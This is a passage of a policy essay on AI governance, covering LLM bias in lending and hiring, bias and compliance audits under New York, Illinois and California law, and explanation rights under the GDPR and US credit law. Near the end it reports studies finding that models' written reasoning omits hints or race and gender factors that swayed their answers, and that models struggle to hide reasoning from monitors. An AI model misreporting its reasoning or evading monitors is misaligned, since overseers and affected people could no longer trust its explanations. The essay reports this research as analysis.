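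The gap was larger among applicants with a low credit score of 640, where the approval rate was 95% for white applicants and less than 80% for Black applicants. If the second rate was 79%, the impact ratio was 0.83, which passes the four-fifths benchmark. But the refusal rates would be 5% and 21%, so a Black applicant would be about four times as likely to be refused as a white applicant with the same file. The benchmark is therefore a poor guide when most applicants are approved. Since the files differed only by race, the result also looks more like disparate treatment than disparate impact, although a model has no intent in the ordinary sense.

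When Bowen and colleagues told the models to avoid bias, the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates shrank. Karvonen and Marks (2025) had less success with that approach in hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they asked GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open-weight models whether to interview candidates whose résumés signalled different races and genders.

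Instructions against bias worked when the prompts were simple. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Despite the instructions against bias, interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, consistently favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The racial pattern was the reverse of the one in the mortgage experiment. The models could infer race from clues such as the college a candidate attended, so removing names would not have been enough.

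The two experiments used different tasks and models, so they do not show which groups language models favor in general, and developers have since replaced most of these models. They do show that a result from one task or prompt can be misleading when applied to another. An employer that relied on the mortgage result would have expected the wrong group to be disadvantaged and trusted a remedy that failed.

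### Whether developers should answer for biased decisions

A good argument for leaving discrimination to rules on uses is that the employer knows the applicants, the job and the prompt, so it can calculate the ratio of selection rates between groups and change its procedure. The developer may know none of these. Dean Ball, who would exempt foundation models from the state discrimination laws, points out in Hyperdimensional that people can bring disparate impact claims under existing civil rights law whether or not a state passes an AI act. This is less reassuring than when he wrote it, because federal agencies have since abandoned those claims, and federal policy now defines discrimination by intent, as he had also proposed.

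In Europe, the CDT paper argues, the laws the drafters pointed to mostly do not cover model developers. The Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks to fundamental rights applies only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most of the AI Act's protections against discrimination apply to finished systems. A recruitment company that builds a high-risk system on somebody else's model has to address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, redesigning the product may not remove it. The model's developer has to examine training data for bias only if it also counts as the provider of the high-risk system. Even these protections will not apply to hiring until December 2027. Existing EU equality law prohibits neutral rules that put a group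 at an unjustified disadvantage, but in hiring it places that duty on the employer.

In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues object more broadly to treating AI as a neutral tool whose effects depend only on its users. They want lawmakers to hold developers accountable for design choices. But they regard bias mitigation alone as a half measure, because a system that works equally well for every group can still manipulate or dominate people. Requiring developers to test for bias would therefore meet only part of their objection.

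If a hundred employers use the same model, an applicant whom it underrates may lose a hundred chances for the same reason, and no single employer's ratio will reveal the pattern. The developer is also better placed than an employer to fix the cause. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps in their experiment to less than 2.5% by finding and neutralising the directions in open-weight models' internal activity that represented race and gender. An employer that rents access to a closed model cannot make such a change, but the model's developer can.

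## Independent audits

An employer has little reason to volunteer a poor impact ratio, and a developer has little reason to volunteer a poor test result. Legislators have therefore tried to make both of them let outsiders check, usually under the name of an audit. Three different jobs share that name:

- Outcome audit: the auditor measures what a system has done to people, for example by comparing how often hiring software selected men and women.
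- Compliance audit: the auditor checks whether a company followed a law or its own written procedures.
- Capability test: an outside evaluator finds out what a model can do, such as break into a practice computer network.

A company can do well on one kind of audit and badly on another. If an employer's software picks women half as often as men, the employer does badly on an outcome audit. But if the law only requires the employer to publish that result, it complies by publishing it.

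### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an outcome audit of automated tools that employers and employment agencies use to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. It applies only if the tool produces a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define "substantially assists or replaces" narrowly to mean that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions from other factors. The law therefore does not cover a recruiter who treats the score as one of several equal considerations.

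The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer then publishes a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, and the rates and ratios. There is no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.40.

An auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the law as a case study, points out that the rules don't settle how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. The audit can also leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as the summary discloses this. Two auditors could therefore publish different ratios for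 the same tool without breaking the rules.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe similar problems from the auditor's side in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They work for Eticas, an audit firm that collected published audits and built software to automate the required tests. The problems they list include unreliable data, the choice of demographic groups and the metrics. Eticas has a commercial interest in more auditing, but these complaints are about the law that created its market.

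The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. It can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. Employers do not have to file their audits with the department, so it has to seek them out.

### Why so few audits appeared

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search, much as a job applicant might, for audit reports and notices about the use of a tool from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

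The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting these numbers. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, but it may also not use such a tool, or have decided that its tool is not covered because recruiters make the final choice. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases, so the study does not show that the other 373 employers broke the law.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Three quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about hiring tools did not reach the department.

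The narrow definition probably explains some of the missing audits, since each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. Complaints are a poor way to find the rest, because an applicant who gets no notice may never learn that software scored her. Employers also have a reason not to publish, since a poor ratio may invite a discrimination claim, while the fine for publishing nothing is modest and the department seldom checks. Neither investigation measured how much each cause contributed, but the comptroller's comparison shows that more careful checking finds more problems.

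### From biased scores to frontier developers

California legislators have treated audits of biased software and audits of frontier developers as part of the same history. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI auditors, starts with a booking program that American Airlines offered to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the program listed American's own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. The next example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants were 77% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score for future violent crime. The analysis then describes a Twitter tool that tended to crop Black faces out of photographs, before turning to Anthropic's calls for outside testing of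 frontier models.

The early independent audits were outcome audits. ProPublica could audit COMPAS without the cooperation of the company behind it by comparing people's scores with public records of who was later charged with a crime. Nobody can audit catastrophic risk this way because there is no such record for it.

California's bills therefore turned to compliance audits. AB 1018, Bauer-Kahan's bill on consequential decisions, would require developers of automated decision systems to hire independent auditors to check that they comply with it. An early version of SB 53 would have required large frontier developers to hire an auditor each year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols. Both clauses gave the auditor access to whatever was reasonably necessary. AB 1018 would make a summary public, whereas the SB 53 clause sent the results to the attorney general. The committee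 lists the two bills as part of one effort, which is good evidence that legislators used a shared template. That template has little in common with Local Law 144's comparison of groups.

The audit clause for frontier models predates both SB 53 and New York's bill. SB 1047 would have required an annual compliance audit from 2026, with access to unredacted documents and a published report. New York dropped its annual audit requirement in March 2026. SB 53 had already lost its audit clause before it passed, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. California legislators also removed audit clauses from bills on health-care AI and companion chatbots. As of July 2026, the committee knew of no enacted California bill that required an independent audit of an AI system.

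### Illinois's audit duty

Illinois kept the independent audit requirement that the other two states had dropped. Parts of its clause closely follow SB 1047, including the review of whether the company has empowered senior staff to ensure compliance and the requirement that the lead auditor sign the report.

A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. It must also have a frontier AI framework from the same day, so the first auditors may have only a short record to examine.

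The text from the Illinois General Assembly limits the audit to "the requirements of this Section", which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. Cooley describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole act, as do Levi and colleagues, but the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and the protections for employees are in other sections. Checking whether an incident report arrived on time is therefore not strictly part of the auditor's job. An auditor will still see some of this material, because the framework must explain how the developer responds to incidents and the developer must follow its framework.

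Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The act doesn't stop an auditor from reviewing its own earlier work for the developer, and it sets no waiting period before the auditor's staff can go to work for the developer.

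The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on site and can restrict note-taking and copying. The clause mentions materials but not staff interviews or use of the models, so developers and auditors may disagree about whether "materials" includes a working model.

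The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and give any recommendations for improvement. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain their methods.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact the report on the same grounds as its framework, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

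A developer that fails to get an audit faces the act's usual penalties. A critical report carries no penalty in itself, though the attorney general could use it as evidence that the developer violated its framework. The effects will extend beyond Illinois because the state's framework duties are nearly the same as those in California and New York. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI regards the three laws as the basis for a de facto national standard and calls this "reverse federalism".

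### Voluntary, federal and embedded auditors

California took a different approach. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed two bills on auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither bill requires a frontier developer to have an audit.

SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations. The Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for them by 1 January 2028. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the arrangement voluntary and flexible. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), confirms that nobody has to hire one of these organisations in order to develop or deploy a model.

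From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 allows only auditors on a state register to sell or conduct audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not audit their own earlier work or assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the past 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The final act only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could accept a job there as soon as the audit ends.

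AB 1405 also requires auditors to state an audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that they did not assess and any important gaps in their access. Illinois has no such rule, so an auditor's report there could omit what the developer withheld.

The EU's Code of Practice relies on capability tests. Developers that have signed its safety and security chapter must generally have independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk, as well as test it themselves. They are exempt from the external testing if the model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process, or if they cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days.

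U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to the Assembly committee's account of the draft, large frontier developers would have to hire, every six months, a verification organisation licensed by a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The organisation would have access to staff and documents, and would check compliance and assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate. The center would review the results and could refer problems to the attorney general.

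In a voluntary accord signed in September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know those standards.

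On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed AB 1, which would place evaluators inside large frontier developers. Her summary of the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), describes them as "state-assigned embedded evaluators." The bill defines large frontier developers as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, regardless of revenue. It would therefore cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which SB 53's strongest duties do not reach.

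| Law or proposal | Who brings in the outsider | What the outsider checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developer, yearly | Compliance with the bill | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53, early version | Large developer, yearly | Compliance with its own safety protocol | Clause removed before passage |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developer, yearly | Compliance | Clause removed in March 2026 |
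| Illinois act | Large developer, yearly | Compliance with the framework and disclosure rules | Begins in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Any company that wishes to | Risks, by methods that the organisation proposes | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer that has signed, for most models with systemic risk | Capabilities and safeguards | In effect |
| Great American AI Act | Large developer, every six months | Compliance and adequacy of safeguards | Discussion draft |
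| White House accord | Six companies | Not yet settled; standards for internal controls due in January 2027 | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| California AB 1 | The state | Large developers, from inside | Introduced in December 2026 |

### The standard an auditor applies

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against accounting rules that somebody else wrote. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes the same approach for AI, with auditors testing a company against criteria fixed in advance. This can work for New York City's Local Law 144, because the city prescribes the calculations.

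In Illinois, auditors mainly judge a developer against the framework it wrote itself. The statute requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these cover matters such as planning an audit and gathering evidence, not how much help with a biological weapon is too much. A developer that commits to less therefore has an easier audit. An auditor can easily check a promise not to release any model that scores above 60% on a certain biology test, whereas a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to break. The law limits this problem somewhat by requiring the framework to cover ten topics and to be public, so readers can see how vague it is.

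In July 2026, California's SB 813 still provided for a seven-member state commission to write a minimum standard and an advanced one. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about health care, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI. The enacted version has no commission, and organisations applying for designation propose their own benchmarks and methods to the agency. This avoids the problem the Chamber raised, but two designated organisations could assess the same model by different standards.

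### Payment and independence

Under Local Law 144 and the Illinois act, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, as in financial audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that reputation keeps accounting firms honest, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But Andersen approved those accounts even though its reputation had been at stake for years. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. No state has an equivalent for AI auditors, although California's agency may investigate complaints and remove an auditor from its register.

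The problem could be worse for frontier models because there are few large developers. A firm that specialises in auditing them might have only three or four clients, and losing one over a harsh report would hurt. Banning fees that depend on the result does not help much, since the developer can hire another auditor the following year.

Government or pooled industry funding could pay for audits instead, as Anthropic, which would be among the companies audited, suggested in a policy framework it published in June 2026. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running its act, and a similar levy could pay for auditors the state selects. Bauer-Kahan's embedded evaluators would at least not be chosen by the company. Evaluators who work in one company every day may come to share its views, but they would also notice much that a yearly visitor would miss.

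### A profession that barely exists

In a letter opposing AB 1405, four industry groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and CCIA) called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials and face legal consequences for misconduct.

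The Assembly committee drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, reasoning that if nobody has decided who may conduct audits and by what rules, the legislature can. AB 1405 was an attempt to do so. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, added that the lack of standards becomes harder to defend as models become more capable. Anthropic had conceded in 2024 that the right tests weren't obvious, but said that the way to find them was to try a system of outside testing and learn from it. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill.

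The industry groups are right that there are too few qualified auditors now, and the EU Code's exception for developers that can't find an evaluator implies as much. The shortage is a good reason to delay an audit requirement, as Illinois did, but a weak reason to have none, since few firms will train auditors for work that nobody has to buy. New York City's experience suggests that poor enforcement is also a danger. Firms such as Eticas were ready to do bias audits there, and the comptroller's complaint was about enforcement. Those audits involved calculating an impact ratio, however, which is far easier than judging whether a laboratory's tests for loss of control are any good.

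California's new register will do little at first to ensure that auditors are competent. Applicants mainly supply information about themselves, their credentials and their methods, and take no examination, although the Transparency Coalition describes the system as a licensing process. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules count as meeting AB 1405's independence and competence standards, which will help large accounting firms enter the market but doesn't show that they understand frontier models. The register also covers only compliance audits, so a laboratory that only runs capability tests probably won't need to join. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to study licences for AI auditors, and may consider a bill in 2027.

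TechNet also objected that California, Ohio and Connecticut were developing different systems whose standards might conflict. Having several systems is a real problem when so few people are qualified, because each additional registration and report takes up some of their time.

### Passing the audit with a dangerous model

A developer can pass an Illinois audit even though its model is dangerous, because the auditor checks whether the company did what it said it would do. For example, a developer's framework might require extra safeguards if a model scores above 60% on a test of biological knowledge. Its new model scores 52%, so the developer records the result, releases the model without the safeguards and publishes its transparency report on time. The auditor confirms all this and correctly finds substantial compliance. A month later, users discover that the model does much better when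 connected to a database of scientific papers, which the test did not account for. Another developer could have a harmless model and still get a bad report for publishing a change to its framework two months late.

Compliance audits transfer readily from hiring software to frontier models because they require only a written rule and evidence of what the company did. They don't require a known use, identifiable victims or a record of past outcomes. An Illinois auditor can therefore complete an audit without learning whether the model is safe, whereas New York City's auditors have to measure the hiring software's actual effects.

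Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The proposal, modeled on aviation safety, replaces the compliance audit with a capability test and adds a consequence for failing. It still needs a pass mark, which is easier to set for aircraft because investigators have decades of crashes to learn from. The Great American AI Act draft makes part of this change by having auditors judge whether safeguards are adequate, but it leaves them to decide what counts as adequate.

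The Illinois audit can still catch a developer that misdescribes its own work. A company might report a test it never ran, or stop using a safeguard after launch while still promising it on its website. An auditor with the unredacted records has a way to discover this, but outsiders who see only published documents have almost none.

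## Notice, explanation and appeal for affected people

A refused applicant learns little about her own case from an audit. Hiring software can have an impact ratio of 0.95 and still reject her because of an error in her file. Automated-decision rules therefore give individuals rights that frontier AI laws almost entirely lack, including notice of the decision, an explanation, and some way to correct the data or contest the result.

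### The GDPR's right to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the particular result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to both.

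A mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling, so CK went to court again.

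An expert appointed by the second court thought that CK needed the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a year of other people's scores for comparison. But the EU court held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must still give the explanation when its system is complex. For a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

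The court tied the explanation to the right to contest a decision under Article 22, since a person who doesn't know the reasons can't argue against them. It also ruled that if a company considers the information a trade secret, the company must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

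CK waited more than five years after her first court victory for this judgment, and few people would persist that long over a €10 phone contract.

### Adverse action notices in the United States

US credit law is older and more prescriptive. Regulation B, set out with official commentary in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refusal must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. Telling her that she fell short of the lender's minimum score is not enough.

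The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, even if their connection with repayment is unclear, as in the commentary's example of the age of the applicant's car. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. A reason that brief would probably not satisfy the EU court.

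Regulators applied the same duty to machine learning. In 2022 the CFPB told lenders that they could not justify a missing explanation by calling their technology "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted in a National Consumer Law Center letter to Congress, 2026). The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders using AI may not choose reasons from the bureau's sample checklist if those reasons are inaccurate.

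The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew both documents on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of others. The underlying regulation still applies. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists adverse action notices among the parts that the bureau left unchanged when it rewrote the regulation in April 2026. Lenders therefore still have the same duty, but less reason to expect the bureau to enforce it when they use complex models.

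Outside credit, federal law requires much less. A landlord or bank that turns someone away because of a consumer report must identify the agency that supplied it but does not have to give reasons. The person can get a free copy of her file from the agency. If the landlord or bank used no such report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not require a notice.

This gap can harm people whose bank accounts are frozen. In 2022 the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people whose accounts it had wrongly frozen or closed, largely because of an automated fraud detection system. The National Consumer Law Center wants Congress to require reasons and a right of dispute for decisions about bank accounts and rental housing as well.

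### Colorado's 30-day notice and Article 86

Colorado's 2026 act covers more kinds of decision. From 1 January 2027, if software materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the deployer must write to that person within 30 days. The enacted text requires the notice to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain how to find out the software's name, version and developer, and what kinds of personal data the deployer used.

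She can then ask to correct inaccurate data and have a person reconsider the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable. She cannot demand corrections to an opinion, prediction or score. The act does not expressly require the principal reasons for the decision, so she could learn less from its notice than from a lender's. It also excludes fraud prevention technology from its definition of consequential decisions, so it would probably not help someone if a fraud detector froze their bank account.

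Article 86 of the EU AI Act will give people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role of a high-risk system in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated. The right depends on the system being classified as high-risk, so people probably can't use it before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

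### One refused loan

Take the earlier loan applicant, whose 8% probability of default was above the bank's 5% limit. Somebody else's unpaid debt is in her credit file by mistake. Suppose the model works by giving points for three factors:

| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who only just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 42 | 2 |
| Existing debts | 18 | 30 | 12 |
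| Repayment record | 20 | 38 | 18 |

In the United States, Regulation B's commentary allows the bank to choose its reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest short. Her largest shortfall is in repayment record, followed by existing debts. If she lost points because of the unpaid debt, the notice must list delinquent credit obligations as a reason. Stating only that the bank used a credit report would not be enough.

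The bank must also identify the credit reporting agency. She gets her file, sees that the debt isn't hers and disputes it with the agency, which normally has 30 days to investigate. Federal credit law does not require the bank to reopen her application, so she may have to apply again. If she lives in Colorado and the bank makes its decision after the new act takes effect, she can ask it to reconsider.

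In the EU, she would normally have to request the explanation, and the bank would usually have a month to reply. It could rerun the application without the debt, get a probability of 4%, and tell her that the debt made the difference. She could have the record corrected. If software alone made the decision, she could also contest it and get human review.

If a loan officer had made the decision after real consideration, the applicant would lose the rights that depend on Article 22. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive fills much of this gap by letting consumers ask for an explanation and a review whenever a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

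### What frontier developers disclose

If the bank had used a frontier model to score her file, the frontier laws would not have given her any of this information. The transparency report would list the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer's report would also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. California requires the report to include a way to contact the developer, but does not require the developer to answer.

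EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on matters such as design, training and energy use, and to give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Developers must also give companies that build on a model separate information about its capabilities and limits. Developers that have signed the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice promise to supply additional information that these companies need within 14 days of a request, barring exceptional circumstances. Most developers of free, open-source models are exempt from both legal duties unless the model has systemic risk.

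Under the Commission's template, a developer publishes a summary of its training data that lists its main public datasets, states whether it used licensed, user or synthetic data, and describes what it collected from the web. For scraped data, it must name the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, with a lower requirement for small companies. A newspaper could use this list to find out whether a developer had copied its site, but the list would not help a loan applicant learn why the model had rated her badly.

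Disclosure to business customers could still help the affected person indirectly, because the bank that owes her an explanation may need information from the developer to produce one. Colorado requires developers to give deployers the information reasonably necessary for their notices, but a frontier developer that forbids the use of its model for consequential decisions will usually have no duty to the bank under that rule.

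### Who decides what stays secret

California lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York and Illinois have similar rules.

Some of these redactions are justified. Publishing the details of a biological weapons test could help someone make a weapon, whereas explaining one person's loan refusal rarely endangers anybody else. But the procedure is much weaker than the one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A company that withholds information from CK must submit it to an authority or court, while a California developer initially decides for itself what to redact and need not submit the redacted passage to anyone for approval.

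### Who may sue

Individuals have the strongest position under the GDPR and US credit law. They have the weakest under the frontier laws.

| Law | What an affected individual can do | Public enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Complain to an authority; sue to enforce her rights or for compensation | Data protection authorities |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Sue for actual damages and, against private lenders, up to $10,000 in punitive damages | CFPB and other federal agencies |
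| Fair Credit Reporting Act, adverse action notice | Get a copy of her file; many courts do not let her sue over a missing notice | Federal agencies and states |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Request correction and reconsideration; no new right to sue | Attorney general |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Request an explanation under Article 86; complain to a national authority | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose chapter | No individual right to an explanation or appeal | European Commission |
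| US state frontier laws | No right to sue over a developer's failure to assess or disclose risks | Attorneys general |

Public enforcement can be limited. Colorado's legislature budgeted $46,190 for the attorney general to implement the act in the first financial year, estimating that the work would take two fifths of one employee's time. Until 2030, the attorney general must also usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before suing.

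Under the AI Act's general-purpose chapter, companies that build on a model may complain formally to the AI Office about its developer, but individuals have no equivalent right. EU law lets approved consumer organisations bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act that harm consumers, which may eventually give people another way to take action against developers.

California's frontier law lets employees sue a developer that punishes them for protected reports. A person injured by a model can sue under ordinary tort law in any of the three states, but would have to prove the case without any right under the frontier statutes to see the developer's unredacted tests.

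### Harm without a decision to appeal

A borrower who is refused a loan can appeal because the bank made a decision about her, based on her own circumstances. Future victims of an engineered virus have no such decision to contest, and they may never have used the AI model used to help make it.

A developer does decide to release its model, though, and that decision affects everyone at risk. American constitutional law draws a similar distinction between government decisions about particular people and those that apply to many people at once. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court held that landowners were entitled to a hearing before the city charged each of them for paving a street. In *Bi-Metallic v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), it denied a hearing to a landowner when Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes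 reasoned that when a rule affects a great many people, they cannot all have a direct voice, and their protection lies in their power over those who make the rule.

A model's release resembles the general tax increase more than the paving charge, so it makes sense that frontier laws offer no individual appeal. But Holmes also relied on the fact that Denver's taxpayers could vote against the officials responsible, and people at risk from a model have no vote over its developer. They need a public body to act for them before release, or at least a chance to comment, like the one US environmental law gives people affected by a federal project. The state frontier laws provide neither a power to stop a release nor a public comment period.

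General-purpose models can also harm identifiable people. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had falsely described a Norwegian man as the murderer of two of his children. An individual right suited this case because he had a specific false statement to challenge. But that right came from the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, and frontier laws add nothing to it.

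### Whether a model can explain itself

US credit law requires a bank's refusal letter to state the real reasons for the refusal. Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to make explanation easier, but copying that reasoning into the letter would comply only if it gave the real reasons.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

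Karvonen and Marks found the same problem in their hiring experiment, where the models' written reasoning gave no sign that race or gender had affected their recommendations. An employer that passed this reasoning on to rejected candidates would have given them a plausible explanation that omitted the unlawful factor.

Stated reasoning is more reliable when a model needs it to do the task. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues made tasks hard enough that models had to work through them in writing. The models then had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor without substantial help. Scoring a short loan file is probably too easy to require written reasoning, so such reasoning may be more useful to a developer watching for a complicated cyberattack than to someone refused a loan. However, all these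 experiments used models that developers have since replaced.

The borrower has a better option, because the kind of explanation the EU court suggested does not depend on the reasons the model generates for its decision. The bank can change one fact in her application and run it again. If the model approves her in 3 of 100 runs with the unpaid debt and in 96 of 100 without it, the debt clearly made the difference. The bank needs the same model version and instructions for this test, so it may be unable to run it if the developer has withdrawn that version. The bank also has to choose which facts to change, so it could miss a factor it didn't think to test, such as race inferred from a college.

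Developers can use the same method on a frontier model, for example by removing a hint and seeing whether the answer changes. But explaining one answer doesn't establish what the model would do for millions of other users. Developers and regulators need evidence about the whole system to establish that.

### Individual rights and oversight of the whole system

Kaminski argues in *Binary Governance* (2019) that automated decisions need both individual rights and oversight of the whole system. She gives three reasons for regulating them: to reduce errors and bias, to respect people's dignity by not treating them as mere objects of a calculation, and to ensure that decisions rest on reasons society accepts. System-wide oversight suits the first aim because a single applicant can't see a pattern of bias across thousands of cases. Individual rights better serve the other two.

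She also argues that each part makes the other work better. Much of the GDPR's oversight relies on companies to help regulate themselves, and people who demand explanations and contest decisions provide an outside check. CK's complaint, for example, revealed that Dun & Bradstreet's explanation to her contradicted its actual rating.

Frontier laws have kept the system-wide part and dropped most of the individual part. The dignity argument is weaker here because a developer that releases a model has not judged any particular person. Kaminski's point about outside checks is stronger because developers write their own frameworks and the public sees only what they publish. Employees who report dangers provide some of the missing scrutiny. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, though they will seldom know what happened inside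 a company.

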